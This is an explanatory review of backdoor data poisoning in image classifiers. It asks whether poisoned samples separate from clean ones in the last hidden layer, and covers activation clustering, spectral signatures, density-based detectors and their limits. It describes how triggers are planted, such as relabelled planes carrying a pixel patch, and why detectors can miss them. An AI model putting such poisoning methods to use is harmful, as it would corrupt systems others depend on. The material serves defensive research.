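# Do Triggered Inputs Separate from Clean Ones in a Backdoored Network's Last Hidden Layer?

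## Backdoor poisoning and the last hidden layer

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bird" or "truck". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a training set of labelled pictures. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the network return a label chosen by an attacker when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means slipping doctored examples into the training set so that the network learns the hidden rule during ordinary training.

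In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the attack and its two goals. The network must stay accurate on ordinary inputs, or its owner will reject it, and it must give the wrong answer when the trigger is present. They first tried the attack on handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in a corner as the trigger. For each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another, at most 0.09% of triggered images received a label other than the attacker's, and the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Their backdoored street-sign classifiers classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. One made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note.

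Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process. Research on separation mostly assumes a weaker attacker who can alter part of the training data but has no control over the training itself.

### 5,000 birds and 500 planes

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) tests attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. One attack aims to make the network classify planes as birds when the image contains a single grey pixel near the bottom right. The attacker adds this pixel to 500 photographs of planes, labels them "bird" and adds them to the training set. The bird class then holds 5,500 images, 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned samples. Bird is the target class and plane the source class.

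Training pushes the network to answer "bird" for all 5,500 images and "plane" for the thousands of unmarked planes elsewhere in the training set. Only the patch consistently distinguishes the marked planes from the unmarked ones, so the easiest way to fit both sets is to associate the patch with the label "bird". That association carries over to marked planes the network has never seen.

Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, define two measures of a backdoor attack's result. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that it assigns to the target class. In one of Tran and colleagues' attacks with bird as the target class, 500 poisoned samples gave a clean accuracy of 92.3% and an attack success rate of 89.8%. A network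 trained on clean data had a clean accuracy of 92.7% and classified only 1.2% of the same triggered images as birds. With 250 poisoned samples, the attack success rate was 74.2%.

Papers calculate poisoning rates with different denominators. The 500 planes are 10% of the original bird class, 9% of the enlarged one and about 1% of the whole training set. If a class makes up a share *q* of the data and the attacker relabels a share *p* of the data into it, poisoned samples form *p*/(*q* + *p*) of that class (Tamang, 2026, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*). On CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the dataset therefore fills half the target class. The rate can also change at evaluation. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports testing an attack with a 10% poisoning rate on a pool of 592 poisoned samples and 3,000 clean ones, which is 16.5% poisoned.

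The plane example is a "dirty-label" attack, since anyone who looks at the 500 pictures can see that they are not birds. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, distinguishes these from "clean-label" attacks, whose poisoned samples keep a plausible label and are harder to catch. Most backdoors work on inputs from any class, so the trigger turns a truck into a bird as readily as a plane, but some are source-specific and work only on inputs from classes the attacker picked.

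### What the last hidden layer holds

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into another list, its activations. It helps to cut a classifier in two just before the end. Everything up to the last hidden layer is the feature extractor *f*, which turns an image *x* into a vector *h*. What remains is one linear layer, with weights *W* and biases *b*, and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities:

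$$h = f(x), \qquad z = Wh + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network returns the class *k* with the largest probability. The vector *h* is the representation. According to the textbook chapter *Representation Learning*, the last layer in ordinary supervised training is typically a linear classifier, and the rest of the network learns to provide it with a representation.

This layout limits what a shared label can imply. Write $w_k$ for the row of *W* that belongs to class *k*. The network prefers "bird" to "plane" exactly when

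$$(w_{bird} - w_{plane}) \cdot h + (b_{bird} - b_{plane}) > 0$$

With ten classes, nine inequalities of this kind define the region where the network's answer is "bird". Two representations in that region can be far apart. The probabilities depend on *h* only through nine differences between scores, so if the last hidden layer has 64 neurons, *h* can move in at least 55 independent directions without changing the output. A difference between poisoned and clean samples could lie entirely in those directions, where it would be undetectable from the network's outputs alone.

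There were good reasons to look first in the last hidden layer. Tran and colleagues tried their detection method directly on the images and found the signal too weak, because ordinary pictures of one class differ so much that one altered pixel is lost in the variation. The early layers of a network respond to edges and patches of colour, and Chen, Carvalho and colleagues argued in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) that such low-level features add mostly noise. On handwritten digits, their detection rates improved when they used the last hidden layer alone. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) had already found that classes in clean networks become steadily easier to separate with a linear boundary at deeper layers.

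Studies differ slightly in where they measure. Tran and colleagues took their main results from the second-to-last residual unit (a small block of layers) because their method removed the most poisoned samples there on average. Tamang uses the output of the third and last residual block, flattened into a vector of 8,192 numbers.

### Which groups to compare

"Triggered inputs separate from clean ones" can mean two things. One is that triggered inputs separate from clean inputs of the source class, which is close to trivial because it must happen wherever the attack succeeds. For example, if the backdoor works, the network labels a photograph of a plane "plane" and the same photograph with the patch "bird". The inequality above then holds for only one of them, so their representations lie on opposite sides of the network's own flat boundary.

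Comparing a network's activations on clean and triggered inputs is useful for studying how a backdoor operates. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of a street-sign network's last convolutional layer separately over clean and triggered images, and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) bases a defence on the same comparison. It estimates the change that a trigger makes in the representation for each class, and identifies the poisoned class by its unusually small estimated change.

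The comparison that matters from here on is between the 500 marked planes and the 5,000 real birds. Both groups are labeled "bird", and the trained network classifies both as "bird". A network could in principle map the marked planes in among the birds and achieve the same training loss, because the linear layer only has to give both groups the same label. The attack's success alone therefore does not imply that the groups separate. If they do, the separation reflects how the network learned the backdoor.

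Chen and colleagues expected poisoned and clean inputs to separate in the last hidden layer. They reasoned that the network labels a real bird "bird" because of bird features but gives a plane with the trigger patch the same label because of plane features together with the patch, and that this difference should show in the activations. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a method for removing backdoors, still starts from this intuition. Experiments in 2018 supported it with two methods. With activation clustering, the poisoned samples formed a second cluster in the target class. With spectral signatures, they shifted the class's mean and left a trace in its directions of greatest variance. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) named the resulting assumption latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters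 in the target class, while every other class forms a single cluster.

### Tools for measuring separation

Take the *n* representations of one class, $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Their mean $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud of points. Their covariance matrix describes its shape:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)(h_i - \mu)^T$$

For any unit vector *u*, $u^T \Sigma u$ is the variance of the points along *u*. This variance is largest along *v*, the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred points $h_i - \mu$. Tran and colleagues score each sample by $((h_i - \mu) \cdot v)^2$, its squared distance from the mean along *v*, and treat the samples with the highest scores as suspect.

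The k-means algorithm divides points into *k* groups. It places *k* centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. A defender can set *k* = 2 to try to separate birds from marked planes. But the algorithm returns two groups for any class, poisoned or not, so the defender needs another rule to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. *SCRUB-FL* treats the smaller group as suspect. Tamang does so only if that group holds at most 35% of the class.

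A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on representations labeled, in this case, "poisoned" or "clean". Training fits a flat boundary between the two groups. When the vectors have more dimensions than there are points, a flat boundary can almost always reproduce any division of the points, including a random one. With 5,500 samples and vectors of 8,192 numbers, for example, a probe could separate 500 randomly chosen birds from the rest. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on samples held out of training.

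The silhouette score puts a number on how well a division fits the points. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, defined it for a single point as

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where *a* is the point's average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. If a marked plane lies on average 2 units from the other marked planes and 5 units from the birds, then *s* = 3/5 = 0.6. A value near 1 means the point sits firmly in its group, 0 means it lies equally far from both, and a negative value means it is closer to the other group. The score for a whole class is usually the mean over all its points, which is how scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, a standard software routine, computes it. In the example that mean is mostly a statement about birds, who outnumber the planes ten to one.

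The silhouette formula uses only distances and a division into groups, however that division was made. Chen and colleagues scored the two groups that k-means had found, and suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for suspecting poison. Qi and colleagues scored the true division into poisoned and clean inputs, and got 0.47 for a patch trigger and 0.26 for a faint image blended over the picture. Comparing the two papers' numbers would mean little because they score different divisions.

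### Knowing the answer and finding it

Those two uses raise different questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether someone who knows which samples are poisoned can draw a boundary around them. A researcher who planted the backdoor can answer this with a probe. The second, which a defender faces, is whether someone who has only the 5,500 vectors can find the 500 poisoned ones. The answer to the second can be no even when the answer to the first is yes, because the two groups may be cleanly separated along a direction in which the class hardly varies. In that case, neither k-means nor the top singular vector is likely to detect the gap.

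Qi and colleagues used 150 poisoned samples with the blended trigger. Given the true labels, the poisoned and clean groups were distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.26. Without the labels, activation clustering found none of the poisoned samples, spectral signatures found 54%, and SPECTRE, a later detector, found 96%. One detector's failure is therefore weak evidence that the groups don't separate.

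Detection sometimes fails mainly because of the scoring, not the representations. Tamang poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and reached a 97.2% attack success rate, yet k-means flagged no samples, and ranking by the top singular vector was barely better than chance (0.545, where 0.5 is guessing). Half the target class was poisoned, so even a correct split would have broken the 35% rule and produced no flags. Tamang does not explain the poor ranking, but it may follow from how the score is calculated. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the two group means are a distance *D* apart, the poisoned mean lies (1 − ε)*D* from the overall mean and the clean mean lies ε*D* from it. At ε = 1/2 these distances are equal, so squared distance from the centre cannot rank one group above the other, however far apart they are. Tamang's results at lower poisoning rates fit this explanation, with the ranking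 scoring 0.934 when 9% of the class was poisoned and 0.811 at 33%.

The clustering rule can also flag clean images by mistake. Tamang trained five networks on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. The rule flagged nothing in three of them, but in the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 clean images. Tamang suspects that near-duplicate images or visual subtypes within a class formed small clusters of their own, but has not confirmed this.

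## 2018: poisoned samples form a second cluster in the target class

Chen and colleagues published activation clustering in November 2018. The method searches a training set for poisoned samples without needing any samples known to be clean. Several earlier defences had assumed access to a trusted dataset, in one case of at least 10,000 handwritten digits.

### From activations to two groups

The defender begins by training a network on the suspect data as it stands, backdoor included, then runs every training sample through the finished network and records its representation. The samples are next sorted by label, so that each class gets its own analysis. (The published algorithm sorts by the label the network predicts, not the one in the dataset. Once a network has fitted its training data, the two almost always agree.)

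Long vectors are hard to cluster because, in many dimensions, the distances to near and far points become similar. Chen and colleagues therefore use independent component analysis to reduce each representation to ten numbers that are as statistically independent of one another as possible. Six or fourteen components worked about as well. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, worked less well.

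Finally, *k*-means with *k* = 2 (2-means) divides each class into two groups. The team also tried three other clustering algorithms and found *k*-means best in speed and accuracy.

### Deciding whether a group is poisoned

Because 2-means splits clean classes too, Chen and colleagues proposed three rules for judging the result.

Exclusionary reclassification removes one group, trains a new network on everything else, and uses that network to classify the removed samples. Let *l* be the number it assigns their training label and *p* the number it assigns the most common other label. If *l*/*p* is below a threshold, by default 1, the method treats the group as poisoned and the other label as the source class. A network that never trained on the marked planes has not learned to associate the patch with birds, so it should classify those images as planes.

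The relative size rule doesn't require retraining. Clean classes tended to split into groups of similar size, at worst 70/30, while in a poisoned class the smaller group matched the share of samples that were poisoned. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class would flag any group smaller than that.

The silhouette rule measures how well the class divides into two groups. If the score is high, the smaller group is suspect. This assumes that poisoned samples make up less than half of the class.

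The zero class in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is an example of all three. The attacker added nines carrying the trigger to this class until they made up 15% of it.

| | Zeros with 15% poison | Clean zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the two groups | 85% and 15% | 47% and 53% |
| Removed samples the new network labels "zero" | 1% | 96% |
| Removed samples the new network labels "nine" | 90% | not applicable |
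| Silhouette score | 0.21 | 0.08 |

For the poisoned class, *l*/*p* is 1/90, or about 0.01, so reclassification flags the group and correctly identifies nine as the source. The published ratio for the clean class is 15.18, which is inconsistent with the 96% in the same table. That percentage leaves so few samples for any other digit that the ratio should be above 20, but both numbers are far above 1. The size rule gives the right answer with a limit of 20% but would have missed the poison with a limit of 10%. The silhouette scores fall on either side of the suggested threshold.

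### Digits, traffic signs and film reviews

With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, 2-means put 99.97% of samples in the correct group. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged samples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned samples that are flagged, was 99.96%. The same procedure applied to raw pixels gave an accuracy of 58.6% and an F1 score of 15.8%, which is no better than the score of about 17% expected from flagging samples by coin toss.

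At 33% poison, however, clustering the raw pixels reached 90.8% accuracy. Some of the separation is already present in the images because the poisoned samples are pictures of a different digit. When few samples are poisoned, the separation is much easier to find in the network's activations than in the pixels.

For traffic signs, the attacker added a picture of a yellow note to images of stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. Clustering separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones perfectly at 15% and 33% poison. Chen and colleagues could not get the backdoor to work at 10% or less, so this dataset provides no evidence about small amounts of poison.

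The film-review attack added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. At 10% poison, 2-means again made no errors. It divided the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and the typical words of the smaller group included "good", "fun" and the signature.

If a class has natural subgroups, 2-means could in principle separate those instead of the poison. To test this, the team merged sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes. 2-means still separated the poison from the merged class, with 99.9% accuracy.

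The traffic warnings class was the hard case for the decision rules. It mixes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, road dips and other signs, and poisoned samples made from stop signs and speed limits were 30% of the class. 2-means still separated poisoned from clean samples perfectly. But the silhouette score was 0.09 both with and without poison, although the paper's text describes poisoned classes as scoring consistently higher. A likely reason is that both groups were internally varied. The score depends on how tight the groups are as well as on the gap between them, so two loose groups can score poorly even when every point is in the correct group.

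Relative cluster size would not have revealed the poisoning either, because the poisoned warnings split 29/71 and two clean MNIST classes had split 30/70. Reclassification worked, as the new network assigned 99% of the removed samples to their source classes and 1% to "warning". Chen and colleagues concluded that it was the best of the three automatic rules, and it is the only one that doesn't rely on the geometry of the clusters.

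Knowing the source class also makes it possible to repair the network by giving the poisoned samples their original labels and continuing training. On an MNIST network trained with 33% poison, the repair took 14 passes through the relabeled samples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to retrain from scratch. Error rates on a mix of clean and triggered images fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

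### Why there should be two clusters

To support their intuition about different features, Chen and colleagues argued that a backdoored network must still distinguish planes from birds to stay accurate on clean data. If a marked plane keeps most of its plane features, its representation should be near those of other planes, which the network has learned to separate from those of birds. Training doesn't require the network to distinguish one kind of bird from another, so natural variation within the class should produce smaller gaps.

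The merged digits fit this account. In a plot of the first three principal components, the poisoned fours, fives and sixes were close to clean examples of the same digits, while the sevens, eights and nines were much less distinct from one another. But this evidence comes from a single plot of one attack, and two clusters would also appear if the network ignored the plane and responded only to the patch. To distinguish these explanations, one must measure how much information about the source class remains in the representation. Researchers took up this question in 2019.

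The same argument made the method look hard to evade. Without knowing the network's architecture or training settings, an attacker would need to make poisoned samples whose representations match those of the target class. Carefully altered images might do this, but Chen and colleagues doubted that a backdoor learned from them would work on new inputs. Altering each input at test time would be less convenient than using a sticker. At first glance, they saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", and they called for further work. Attacks designed to evade the method began to appear the following year.

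IBM included the method in its open-source security library, described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), and 2-means remains in use. *SCRUB-FL* runs it alongside spectral signatures and treats a sample as suspect if either method flags it.

### What 2-means assumes about size and shape

K-means looks for the division that minimises the total squared distance from points to the centres of their groups. With two groups of $N_1$ and $N_2$ points and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, this is the same as maximising

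$$N_1 N_2 \,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2$$

as He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, explains. The product $N_1 N_2$ is largest when the groups are equal, which pulls the result towards an even split. Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, had documented the tendency in experiments. It accounts for the near-even splits of clean classes on which the relative size rule depends, but it also makes small amounts of poison hard to find.

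A rough calculation shows how hard. Suppose that a fraction ε of a class is poisoned and lies a distance *D* from the clean samples, and that the class also varies in some unrelated direction with standard deviation σ. Divided by the square of the class size, the expression above gives the true split a value of ε(1 − ε)*D*². Cutting the class in half along the unrelated direction puts the two means about 1.6σ apart if the variation is bell-shaped, for a value of about 0.64σ². The true split therefore beats the even one only when

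$$D > \frac{0.8\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

With 500 marked planes among 5,500 images, the gap must exceed 2.8 standard deviations. That threshold falls to 1.7 at 33% poison and rises to 5.1 at 2.5%, which may be why raw pixels failed at 10% poison and did fairly well at 33%.

The shape of the clusters also matters. In *What to Do When K-Means Clustering Fails*, Raykov, Boukouvalas and colleagues (2016) point out that k-means treats every cluster as a sphere of the same radius, so it may split a long cluster in two and group a small neighbour with one of the halves. They also show that it fails on three round, well-separated clusters that hold 69%, 29% and 2% of the points.

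The scikit-learn guide *Demonstration of k-means assumptions* disputes part of this. It accepts that elongated clusters and unequal spreads are limits, but notes that no theorem requires clusters to be equal in size. In its example, k-means correctly separated clusters of 500, 100 and 10 points after ten random starts. The two positions are compatible. K-means can find a small cluster if it is far enough from the others. Some failures occur because the search stops at a poor solution, and more starts can fix those, but they can't help when the even split has the higher value.

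### Clusters found by density

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes a defence that relaxes these assumptions. It fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, each with its own size and shape, and uses a statistical criterion to set their number. On MNIST, the defence found one cluster in each clean class and two in a poisoned one, as expected from Chen's account. On CIFAR-10, it sometimes found more than one in clean classes. Because an extra cluster doesn't prove poisoning, the defence also blurs the images slightly and counts how many predictions change.

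Density-based clustering also doesn't assume that clusters are bell-shaped. The best-known algorithm, DBSCAN, takes a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. Any point with at least that many points within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and points outside the radius of every core point are outliers. Clusters can have any size or outline, and their number follows from the data, but one radius has to suit every cluster. DBSCAN was among the algorithms that performed worse than k-means in the 2018 experiments.

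Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) based a defence on this second cluster in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*. They reduce each class's representations to two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and then cluster them with DBSCAN. With UMAP, poisoned samples were easy to distinguish in every layer they tried, not only the last. But UMAP doesn't preserve large distances faithfully, so a wide gap in two dimensions may not be wide in the original space.

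Because clean classes often form several clusters, Guo and colleagues test how each cluster affects the network's output. Using the full representations, they take the cluster's mean and subtract the mean of a few known clean images from the class under test. They add the difference to the representations of clean images from other classes, set negative entries to zero, and pass the result through the rest of the network. They count the cluster as poisoned if the share of these images that the network now assigns to the class under test reaches a threshold. Their settings give a threshold of 2% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for photographs of faces.

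For the marked planes, the difference would contain the effect of the patch plus whatever distinguishes planes from birds. Adding it to a truck's representation should make the network answer "bird". A clean cluster's mean differs from the class mean only by ordinary variation, and adding that difference should not change a truck's label. The test's success is evidence that a single shift captures some of the trigger's effect and carries over to at least some images of other classes. Because the threshold is so low, success doesn't show that the shift works on most of them.

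Guo and colleagues compared their method with activation clustering on MNIST, using a 3 × 3 pixel trigger. The figures below are areas under the detection curve, averaged over target classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Poisoned share of the target class | Activation clustering | Density and centroid test |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.949 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.994 |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.999 |
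| 13.4% | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 55% | 0.001 | 1.000 |

The poisoned samples are separate from the clean ones at both the lowest and highest poison rates in the table, but activation clustering fails at each for a different reason. With little poison, 2-means seems to miss the boundary between the two groups, as the calculation above would suggest. At 55% poison, it finds the boundary almost perfectly, but the clean samples are the smaller group, so the size rule flags them as poisoned.

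The result at 9.6% is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect split that Chen and colleagues reported at 10%. The two teams used different networks and triggers. Chen's poison for each digit came from a single source class, while Guo's came from all nine others, which may have made it more scattered. At a fixed threshold, activation clustering caught 39.5% of Guo's poisoned samples on average and flagged no clean ones. That average is consistent with almost complete success on about four target digits in ten and failure on the rest, but the published averages can't confirm this pattern.

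Unlike the original method, the density method needs those few clean images from every class, but it works even when representations vary widely within a class. On photographs of faces, which vary in this way, it caught 98.8% of poisoned samples with almost no false alarms.

Later work also used density but applied it differently. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) studies CLIP, a type of model trained to match images with captions, and measures each sample's distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour instead of clustering. As the poisoning rate rises, this distance stays about the same for clean samples but drops sharply for poisoned ones, which crowd together around the shared trigger. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), which deals with network intrusion detection, uses an algorithm derived from DBSCAN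 to cluster input features' contributions to the output instead of activations. It treats the largest cluster as normal, and a person then inspects the features that stand out in the other clusters.

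## 2018: the shift in the mean and the spectral signature

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2018, Tran and colleagues presented another way to find the marked planes. Their method looks for the poisoned group's effect on the mean and covariance of the whole class. A defender can compute both without knowing which samples are poisoned. Activation clustering, by contrast, tries to recover the poisoned group itself.

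### Two groups in one covariance matrix

Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned. Let *D* be the distribution of the clean representations, with mean $\mu_D$ and covariance $\Sigma_D$, and let *W* be the distribution of the poisoned ones, with mean $\mu_W$ and covariance $\Sigma_W$. Write $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$ for the difference between the means. The class as a whole, *F*, then has the mean

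$$\mu_F = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_D + \varepsilon\mu_W$$

The clean mean is offset from $\mu_F$ by εΔ, and the poisoned mean by −(1 − ε)Δ. Measured around $\mu_F$, each group's spread is its own covariance plus a term for this offset: $\Sigma_D + \varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^T$ for the clean samples and $\Sigma_W + (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^T$ for the poisoned ones. Weighting the two by 1 − ε and ε and adding them gives

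$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^T$$

The first two terms are the variation within the birds and within the marked planes. The third exists only because the means differ. It adds variance ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ and none perpendicular to it.

The top singular vector *v* points in the direction of greatest total variance. In a clean class, that might reflect background colour or the bird's size in the picture. A small gap between the groups leaves *v* roughly where it was. As the gap widens, the variance along Δ overtakes the natural variation and *v* swings towards Δ. (If clean samples hardly vary along Δ, the gap has more ground to make up and the method can miss it, a weakness that a 2021 detector addressed.)

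### A sufficient gap

Tran and colleagues call the two groups spectrally separable if some threshold on the distance from $\mu_F$ along *v* divides them well enough: less than a share ε of the clean samples lies beyond it, and less than a share ε of the poisoned samples lies within it. They prove that this holds whenever

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction.

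The proof first shows that *v* must point roughly along Δ. No direction has more variance than *v*, and the direction of Δ has at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Along *v*, ordinary variation contributes at most σ², so the gap has to supply the rest:

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \;\le\; v^T\Sigma_F v \;\le\; \sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(v\cdot\Delta)^2$$

Under the condition on Δ, and with ε below one half, this implies that (*v*·Δ)² is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², so *v* is within about 35 degrees of the line joining the two means.

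The remaining step is to fit a threshold between the groups. Let *a* be the distance between the two means along *v*. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share ε of any distribution with standard deviation at most σ lies more than σ/√ε from its mean. The clean mean is at distance ε*a* from $\mu_F$ and the poisoned mean at (1 − ε)*a*, so a threshold fits if (1 − 2ε)*a* is at least 2σ/√ε. The first step gives *a* ≥ 2σ/√ε, which is enough if one ignores the factor 1 − 2ε, as the published proof does.

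For 500 marked planes, keeping the factor would raise the constant from 6 to about 7. This hardly matters, since Tran and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constant. As ε approaches 1/2, the factor approaches zero and the argument fails. The same problem may have caused Tamang's ranking to fail when half the class was poisoned.

### The bird class in numbers

Tran and colleagues published the following figures for two attacks. The singular values are those of the matrix of centred representations.

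| Class | Shift in the mean | 1st singular value | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and marked planes | 6.194 | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and marked cars | 7.343 | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

The paper doesn't compare these figures with its theorem, but they fall short of the theorem's condition. Adding the planes moves the class mean by ε‖Δ‖, which is 6.194. With 500 poisoned samples among 5,500, ε is 1/11, so ‖Δ‖ is 11 × 6.194, or about 68. The largest variance among clean birds, σ², is the square of the top singular value divided by the number of birds, 1,194²/5,000, or about 285. The condition requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 6 × 285 × 11, or about 18,800. It is only about 4,600, so ‖Δ‖ is about half as large as the theorem requires.

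Yet the top singular value rises from 1,194 to 1,613. The condition guarantees success above a certain gap but doesn't rule it out below that gap. It is stricter than necessary partly because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold for every possible distribution. Keeping a tail below 1/11 takes 3.3 standard deviations under Chebyshev's inequality, but only 1.7 for a normal distribution. The birds may also vary less along Δ than in the direction in which they vary most, which sets σ².

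The covariance formula explains the rise better than the theorem does. The gap alone adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², about 384, to the variance along Δ, which is more than the largest variance of clean birds in any direction, 285. The measured top variance of the mixed class is 1,613²/5,500, or 473. If marked planes vary no more than birds do, ordinary variation can account for at most 285 of this, which puts *v* within about 46 degrees of Δ. The second and third singular values of the mixed class are also almost the same as the birds' first and second, 1,194 and 1,116, which is consistent with the gap adding one new direction with a larger singular value. The cats show the same pattern.

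The description of the numbers used here follows the paper's text, but the table's caption describes them as singular values of the covariance matrix. If the caption is correct, σ² would be 1,194, and the condition would be even further from holding.

A gap of 68 is about four times the birds' largest standard deviation. The rough rule for *k*-means gives a threshold of 2.8 for this share of poison, so 2-means should find the marked planes as well.

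Simpler statistics separate the groups less well. Tran and colleagues plotted the length of each representation and its projection on a random direction, and the groups overlapped heavily in both plots. The table suggests a reason why length works poorly. The mean of the bird class moves by 6.194, but its length changes only from 78.75 to 78.86, so the shift is almost perpendicular to the mean.

### Score, remove, retrain

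The detection algorithm follows from the model. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and, within each class, scores every sample by its squared distance from the class mean along *v*. The defender then removes the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times the maximum number an attacker could have poisoned, and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

The algorithm doesn't check whether a class is poisoned, so with a limit of 500 it removes 750 images from every class. In the bird example, that is 7,500 of the 50,500 images, most of them clean. The defender also has to supply the limit.

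On CIFAR-10 this worked well. The main results cover eight attacks, each run with 500 and with 250 poisoned images. Between 0 and 7 of the 500 survived the removal, and up to 57 of the 250. Even those 57 were too few to sustain the backdoor. After retraining, the attack success rate was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the trigger. Across all sixteen runs, the retrained networks' attack success rates were within 0.8 percentage points of that baseline, and their clean accuracy stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%.

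Fewer poisoned images survived when the backdoor was stronger. Among the eight runs with 250 poisoned images, 57 remained after the attack with a 74% success rate, 24 at 83%, 10 at 89%, and 7 at 90%. None remained in the four runs with success rates near 98% or above. The success rate reflects how well the network learned the trigger, so this pattern is what one would expect if learning the trigger creates the gap.

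The signal in raw images remained too weak to detect even after Tran and colleagues turned off the random flips and shifts of training images, which would have moved the trigger. They repeated the experiments with VGG, an older network design, and found that 250 poisoned images were often too few to install the backdoor. When they used 500, at most 23 remained after the removal step.

Later defences still project samples onto the top singular vector, but some do not square the projection. *SCRUB-FL* scores a sample by its signed projection and flags values far above the mean. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, poisoned samples may land at the bottom of the ranking, so this rule needs some way of choosing which end to inspect.

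### Harmless outliers

The covariance formula applies to any subgroup, poisoned or clean. If 9% of the clean birds were ostriches and the network placed them 68 units from the others, they would add the same term to Σ_F as the marked planes do, and the algorithm would remove them.

This worried the conference's reviewers. One objected that Tran and colleagues' theory assumes a clean class without distinct subgroups, whereas a class such as "mammals" may contain bears, dogs and cats. The reviewer remained unconvinced after the rebuttal because a varied class of dogs does not test separate subgroups. Great Danes and chihuahuas differ greatly, but other breeds fill the space between them. The paper also had not tested the defence on harmless outliers or against an attacker who knew about it.

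The published version includes one experiment on subgroups. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and poisoned it with marked cars. An equal split between subgroups is a hard case because ε(1 − ε) is largest at one half. A gap between cats and dogs adds three times as much variance as an equally wide gap between the pets and a poisoned group that makes up one eleventh of the class. Still, no poisoned image survived in any of eight runs. In the reverse attack, with marked pets labelled as cars, at most six survived.

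So the trigger stood out more than the difference between cats and dogs. But the pets experiment doesn't settle what happens to small harmless groups, which would score as outliers in a way that half a class cannot. In the classes without poison, the algorithm discards the most atypical images by design. Losing a rare kind of bird this way would barely change accuracy averaged over the whole test set.

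Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), from the same research group, later argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted pictures of hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The hats then worked as a trigger, pushing predictions for other images towards "cat". Natural features can also act as triggers without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes an ImageNet classifier more likely to answer "tennis ball", and antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10. On this view, a spectral signature is evidence of a strong feature in a minority of the examples, and identifying that feature as poison requires a further assumption.

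### Tests beyond the first dataset

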